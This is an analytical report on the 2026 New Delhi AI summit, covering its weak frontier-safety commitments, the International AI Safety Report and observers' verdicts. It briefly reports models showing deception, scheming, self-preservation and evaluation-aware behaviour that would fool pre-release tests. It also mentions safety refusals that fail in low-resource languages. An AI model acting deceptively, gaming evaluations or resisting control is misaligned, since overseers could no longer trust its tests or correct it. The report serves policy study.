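The second commitment is to work together on testing AI systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests cover poorly. The companies are to develop adaptable tools and benchmarks for this. Vaishnaw called it especially vital for the Global South.

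This pledge could improve frontier safety more than its wording suggests. A model might refuse to explain in English how to make a poison but answer the same question in a language that its safety training hardly covered. Multilingual tests would reveal this problem if they included dangerous requests. The companies have promised to evaluate how well their systems work across languages, but they can decide whether to look for this kind of failure.

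| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company defines the risks it considers intolerable | None |
| Testing | Safety tests before and after deployment | Tests across languages, cultures and local uses |
| Consequence of a bad result | No deployment if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | None |
| Protection of models | Security controls for unreleased weights | None |
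| Publication | Safety frameworks and how the company is accountable for them | Aggregated statistics on use |
| Signatories | 16, later 20 | 13 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments. The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the Seoul ones, but the two sets have almost no content in common. Perrigo noted that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks.

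The figure of 13 signatories comes from Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names 11: the seven companies above and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Those four had not signed in Seoul, and they took on no duties concerning dangerous capabilities in New Delhi. The French company Mistral AI, the Emirati institute TII and a Chinese developer had signed in Seoul but are not among the 11.

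Ravindran said that two companies, which he did not name, declined to sign and that this "unfortunately sidetracked" the process. The difference between 13 and 11 is also two, but this is probably a coincidence, since Singh and colleagues describe all 13 as signatories. A company missing from the shorter list did not necessarily refuse to sign, as it may never have been invited.

The refusals are surprising because the pledges require so little. Ravindran said the organisers had deliberately kept the required guarantees "lightweight". He still values the pledges as a public promise to consider the Global South, regardless of how the follow-up turns out.

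The companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of a G7 initiative. Companies use the framework to publish answers to the same questions about how they manage AI. Reports would let outsiders compare companies, but the commitments do not penalize a company that publishes little. The usage statistics are not due until the Geneva summit in 2027, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept that promise.

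Companies' record on earlier pledges is a reason for caution. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments. By the institute's own standards, Anthropic earned the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakening matters more than the grades for New Delhi, because the summit left those voluntary commitments as the main international check on frontier developers and did nothing to reinforce them.

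Newer promises have come from outside the summit series. Besides the White House plan, several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed in December to ten principles for responsible development, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These Dumfries House Principles followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

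### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the work. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

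The experts found that AI was improving faster than many specialists had expected and that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. Methods for managing the risks were also improving but were still insufficient. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Some frontier models now showed early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (the ability to recognise the circumstances they are in).

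Situational awareness is a particular problem for the approach agreed in Seoul, because developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave the same way afterwards. A model that can recognise a test may behave well during testing and differently once people are using it. The developer would then find the risk below its threshold and release the model in good faith. The Seoul pledges depend on tests that can detect this difference, and the New Delhi commitments do not address the problem.

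India's government was closely involved in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). India was represented on the report's advisory panel, along with Brazil, China and Kenya, and an Indian minister wrote a foreword. The advisers gave only technical feedback, so their governments did not commit themselves to any policy. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. In the same month, it endorsed a political declaration. Neither the scientific report nor the declaration had legal force, so the United States probably treated them differently because the report described specific dangers and the declaration did not.

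PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said the report's findings would inform discussions at the Indian summit. They may have done so, but the summit's declaration neither cites the report nor repeats its findings. This is true of both the final text and the draft of 10 February, which came a week after the report. The two company commitments do not take up the report's findings on frontier risk either.

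In June, when asked to recommend something on AI safety that everybody should read, Ravindran chose the assessment, but he preferred the previous edition and said he disagreed with many things in the current one, without specifying which. He and Bengio now sit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members presented their first report in the summer of 2026. They argued that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

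## How did observers judge the summit's treatment of frontier risk?

Few observers dispute that the summit's official results contained little about frontier risk, but opinions differ on whether this was a mistake. Some thought governments had wasted a chance to restrain AI companies. Others thought a summit in the Global South had to begin with what people there could gain from AI.

### The case that Delhi neglected the danger

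Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent campaigner on AI safety, told the news agency AFP on 17 February that technology companies were in an arms race that could end in human extinction (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies would each like to stop, and says some have told him so privately, but that investors would fire anyone who stopped alone. He argued that only governments can make them all stop together. He called letting companies play Russian roulette with humanity "a total dereliction of duty" and said he had come to Delhi to help governments understand this.

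Four days later, after the declaration came out, he was milder. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all, according to Free Malaysia Today. He wanted countries to develop them into binding law. This faint praise fits his argument, because if no company can stop alone, a forum where they make promises together is worth keeping. But the companies promised usage statistics and multilingual tests, which are a poor starting point for a law against the dangers he describes.

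Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific assessment, spoke in Delhi more about the technology than about the diplomacy. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI may already have dangerous capabilities, so scientists need to evaluate it carefully. He also called its intelligence "jagged", meaning a system can be powerful at some tasks and weak at others. These remarks did not assess the declaration. According to Transformer, he went into the summit not expecting huge announcements.

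The research organisation IAPS offers the most detailed criticism of the official texts in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, which contrasts them with executives' predictions on stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI with general human-level ability could arrive within five years. Governments responded with what IAPS calls largely aspirational language drawn from past UN resolutions. IAPS describes the company pledges as a retreat from those made at the Seoul summit.

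IAPS adds that the Seoul pledges had limited practical effect. Several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they promised, and companies were inconsistent about transparency and outside evaluation. This weakens any claim that Delhi gave up a working system of protection. Governments also had good reason to ask the signatories for the missing frameworks, but the Delhi texts contain no such request.

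AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international dialogue on AI safety, gathered about 250 officials, researchers and company staff in Delhi on 18 February. Its co-founder Cyrus Hodes complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of AI summits "and, we fear, from the agenda", Asianet Newsable reported. But the group had also scheduled a ministerial-level panel on safety coordination for 20 February, during the main proceedings.

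Nicolas Miailhe, another co-founder, worried before the summit that the programme's breadth would dilute the work begun at Bletchley. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, he said a good consultant faced with seven chakras would advise pushing one thing, "maybe two".

The organisers rejected this criticism. Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told Transformer that the agenda was comprehensive and that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion. But he also said that conversations had moved on from Bletchley and that, over the past two years, "the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about models that didn't exist for most of that time. Transformer noted that only a week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their newest models might be seriously dangerous.

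### The defence: start with what people need

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, made the fullest defence of the summit in his June interview with Carnegie India. He said that opening the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" is the wrong way to frame it in the Global South, where AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services for very large numbers of people. He thinks countries should encourage AI's use and work out the necessary safeguards as it spreads.

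He also argues that trust is a broader aim than safety, because AI should be safe and people should be able to see that it is. A nurse who distrusts a sound diagnostic tool will not use it, so her patients will not benefit. But good publicity can also make people trust a dangerous system, so a summit that aims for trust still needs someone to check that AI systems are safe.

Some people who work on frontier risk accept part of his case. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the AI safety field had historically done a poor job of bringing the Global South into the conversation. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said much the same.

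His argument is weaker on what frontier risk includes. The 0.0001% figure is rhetorical, not an estimate, and extinction was never the only concern. The earlier summits also considered the risk that AI could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and those attacks can hit a country that builds no frontier models.

The summit could also have combined the two aims. In a letter to the organisers, Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the Future of Life Institute, recommended joint mechanisms through which Global South countries could help evaluate extreme-risk capabilities. They also recommended giving those countries a voice in international work on biosecurity and loss of control. This would have given the Global South a larger role in frontier safety without delaying improvements such as better clinics. The Trusted AI Commons could hold some of the necessary tests, but its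 framework does not require anyone to run them.

Lucia Velasco, a researcher at the Oxford Martin School, objects on practical grounds to discussing frontier risk at a meeting like Delhi's. She asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. She and her co-authors have proposed that a small group of leading AI countries and companies handle advanced AI, while a wider group discusses public benefits. The small group could share sensitive test results more easily, but most of the people an accident or attack might harm would have no representative in it, which is close to the problem India set out to correct.

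### Did 60% of the events deal with safety?

Ravindran also denied that the summit sidelined safety. He said that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of its events and discussions focused on access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. The notes that Carnegie India published with the interview repeat the figure without "I would say" and list the topics as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", with trust in place of access.

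Leaving out access matters because it was one of the summit's main themes. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by Fathom, an American non-profit that attended, puts the number of official sessions at 400. If, for example, 150 of them concerned access, 70 cross-border collaboration and 30 safety, Ravindran's statement would be correct, since those 250 sessions make up 62.5% of the programme. But only 7.5% of the programme would be about safety, and an even smaller share might concern frontier models.

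These numbers are invented, and the real share could be much higher. Tech Policy Press published a breakdown of the sessions by organiser, in which government bodies helped organise about 40% and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. This doesn't show how many sessions were about safety, because a ministry or a company can hold a session on safety too. Finding that out would require sorting the programme by subject.

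Ravindran's claim that people in Delhi did discuss safety is better supported. At a session on the scientific assessment, for example, Bengio and other experts warned that governments may be unprepared for AI systems that act on their own, according to *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The critics mainly complain that such warnings had no visible effect on the texts.

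### What surprised people after February

By June, new AI capabilities had made the defence harder to maintain. Nidhi Singh, who interviewed Ravindran, pointed out that models could now find software flaws by themselves and exploit them through multi-step attacks, abilities that would have seemed speculative a year earlier. Ravindran compared such developments to black swans, rare events that nobody plans for, and conceded that people had not expected this one.

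He did not consider it a catastrophe. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before an attacker does, and he expects developers will soon test all new code this way, but he foresees disruption in the meantime. India has to rely on foreign models for its defence because its own developers had concentrated on other uses of AI. He noted that only two countries control the most capable systems. He would like India to join them, or at least to use its large market as leverage to negotiate access. He said twice that he had no good answer on what a fair arrangement would look like.

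This concession somewhat weakens his earlier argument. A hospital in Lucknow that runs old software is exposed to cyberattacks that use frontier models, whether or not India builds such models or the hospital uses AI. Ravindran may still be right that extinction was a bad opening topic for Delhi. But cyberattacks would have been an easy frontier risk to explain to the governments attending, and the declaration doesn't mention them.

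He also believes the debate overlooks slower harms, such as emotional dependence on AI. He cited a study in which people who had been rude to someone online became less willing to apologise after discussing the incident with a model, because its replies supported their side. He said researchers should not wait for an answer to existential risk before studying such harms. That is reasonable, though it is an argument for studying both kinds of risk.

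### The complaint about rights and corporate power

Human rights groups criticised the summit just as sharply, but for different reasons. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the summit's rhetoric with harmful uses of AI in India, which she said were entrenching state and corporate control. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* lists the practices that concern Amnesty: predictive policing, facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, and automated decisions about welfare. Amnesty wants enforceable rules and a remedy for people whose rights are violated by AI systems. A coalition of digital rights groups also complained that the summit had not taken up calls for transparency requirements and independent oversight.

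Writers at Tech Policy Press objected that the summit favoured companies. Executives met heads of state at a CEO Roundtable and a Leaders' Plenary, while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable platform. Tech Policy Press also reported that the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech. In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) saw the event as the logical conclusion of a shift, begun in Paris, from safety and regulation to innovation.

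The organisers could answer that they had opened the summit to the public for the first time. S. Krishnan of MeitY described this as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Estimates of attendance range from 250,000 to 600,000, against a couple of hundred people at Bletchley, but the size of the crowd had little bearing on who influenced the results. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed the public access but pointed out that the summit excluded civil society once the chief executives arrived.

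These complaints overlap with Russell's because both sides want binding law, but they want different laws. Testing frontier models would not protect a widow who loses subsidised food because a welfare office uses simple, faulty software. A ban on police use of face recognition would not stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid, so the summit could have satisfied Amnesty completely without doing anything about frontier risk.

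### Mixed verdicts

Several observers found the summit valuable but were disappointed by its commitments. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the American think tank Brookings, called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". They still thought that safety had survived as a practical problem of testing and standards. They reported that panels on evaluation mostly showed how hard the work is, since new models quickly outgrow the benchmarks. They suggested starting with the reliability of known abilities. This would help a ministry buying a chatbot, but frontier risk often comes from an ability that nobody has noticed yet.

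Brookings also drew some hope from the American endorsement, which might indicate that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". Both readings fit the facts, because a government could easily sign a text that requires nothing of it, whether or not it wanted to cooperate.

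CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, praised the Trusted AI Commons as a real gain for countries with few resources. It found India closer to the American position than to the European one, with far more attention to opportunity than to risk. It also saw a wide gap between the summit's proclamations and the commitments made. CPPR touched on frontier risk in recommending that India regulate a few non-negotiable matters, such as human intervention in AI systems that act autonomously.

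Fathom's participants wrote that India had "traded governance ambition for broad-based access". They left with wins to report, but also with concerns about the state of global AI governance. Casovan gave the most favourable of the mixed accounts in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, where she found so much emphasis on cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the first summit, at Bletchley in Britain. The resemblance is in tone, since her examples are about languages, adoption and pooling expertise, whereas the governments at Bletchley were cooperating against specific dangers.

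Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits and places himself in the middle. In his podcast with Singh, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he argues that a global conversation about risks is impossible unless it also takes seriously what each country stands to gain. He says that people who were already comfortable before fossil fuels saw them very differently from people who needed cheap fertiliser and transport. His conclusion is similar to Ravindran's, but he is more worried about the models themselves. He thinks people still underrate the risk of losing control, and cites early evidence of models that scheme, misrepresent things and, in controlled experiments, show signs of self-preservation.

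Cuéllar's organisation is not neutral, since its Indian centre contributed to the summit's results. His argument that a worldwide discussion of risk requires talking about benefits first also depends on that discussion eventually taking place.

### What later events add

India's first major statement on the subject after the summit came on 7 July 2026, when the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh addressed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva open to all countries. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as foundations of AI governance, and said the Delhi summit had reflected them. This description is generous, since the summit's declaration never mentions risk or harm. Singh also warned against letting technology outrun diplomacy. But he said the Global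 South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governance, the same order of priorities as at the February summit.

The debate changed more inside India. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that incidents in September involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had revived the question of whether the country needs binding oversight and independent testing of frontier models. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), called for a body that tests models for risk and develops the science of measuring it. India has had an institute of that name since 2025, so the demand suggests that not everyone believes the existing network of universities and research centres does this job.

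Other observers still held the view that had prevailed at the summit. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued that because India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern than an existential threat.

The White House accord of 29 September, the voluntary safety pact between President Trump and leading AI companies, intensified the debate. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Indian industry experts wanted the country to build a framework suited to its own languages, scale and uses of AI rather than copy the accord. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough, and many favoured a mix of voluntary and binding rules. Their main concerns included large-scale cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, deepfakes and fraud. The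 government was also considering new legislation, although the gaps it acknowledged were in areas such as deepfakes and synthetic content.

### Hopes for Geneva

Soon after the Delhi summit, Casovan wrote that the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit had not announced a date and that people were speculating about July. Participants have mostly said what they want that summit to do about safety, without setting out plans. Ravindran wants the Geneva summit to keep the focus on the Global South, produce more results that people can use and commit more resources to carrying them out. Money would help the Commons develop its own tests.

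Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda, and they want financial support for participants who cannot afford one of the world's most expensive cities. Cuéllar, whose suggestion bears most directly on frontier risk, would like countries to share methods for testing whether models scheme or could escape human control, and to combine this with research on how AI is changing families and workplaces. Governments could share test methods without first agreeing on binding rules, and the research would give countries that wanted the Delhi summit to focus on everyday life a reason to take part.
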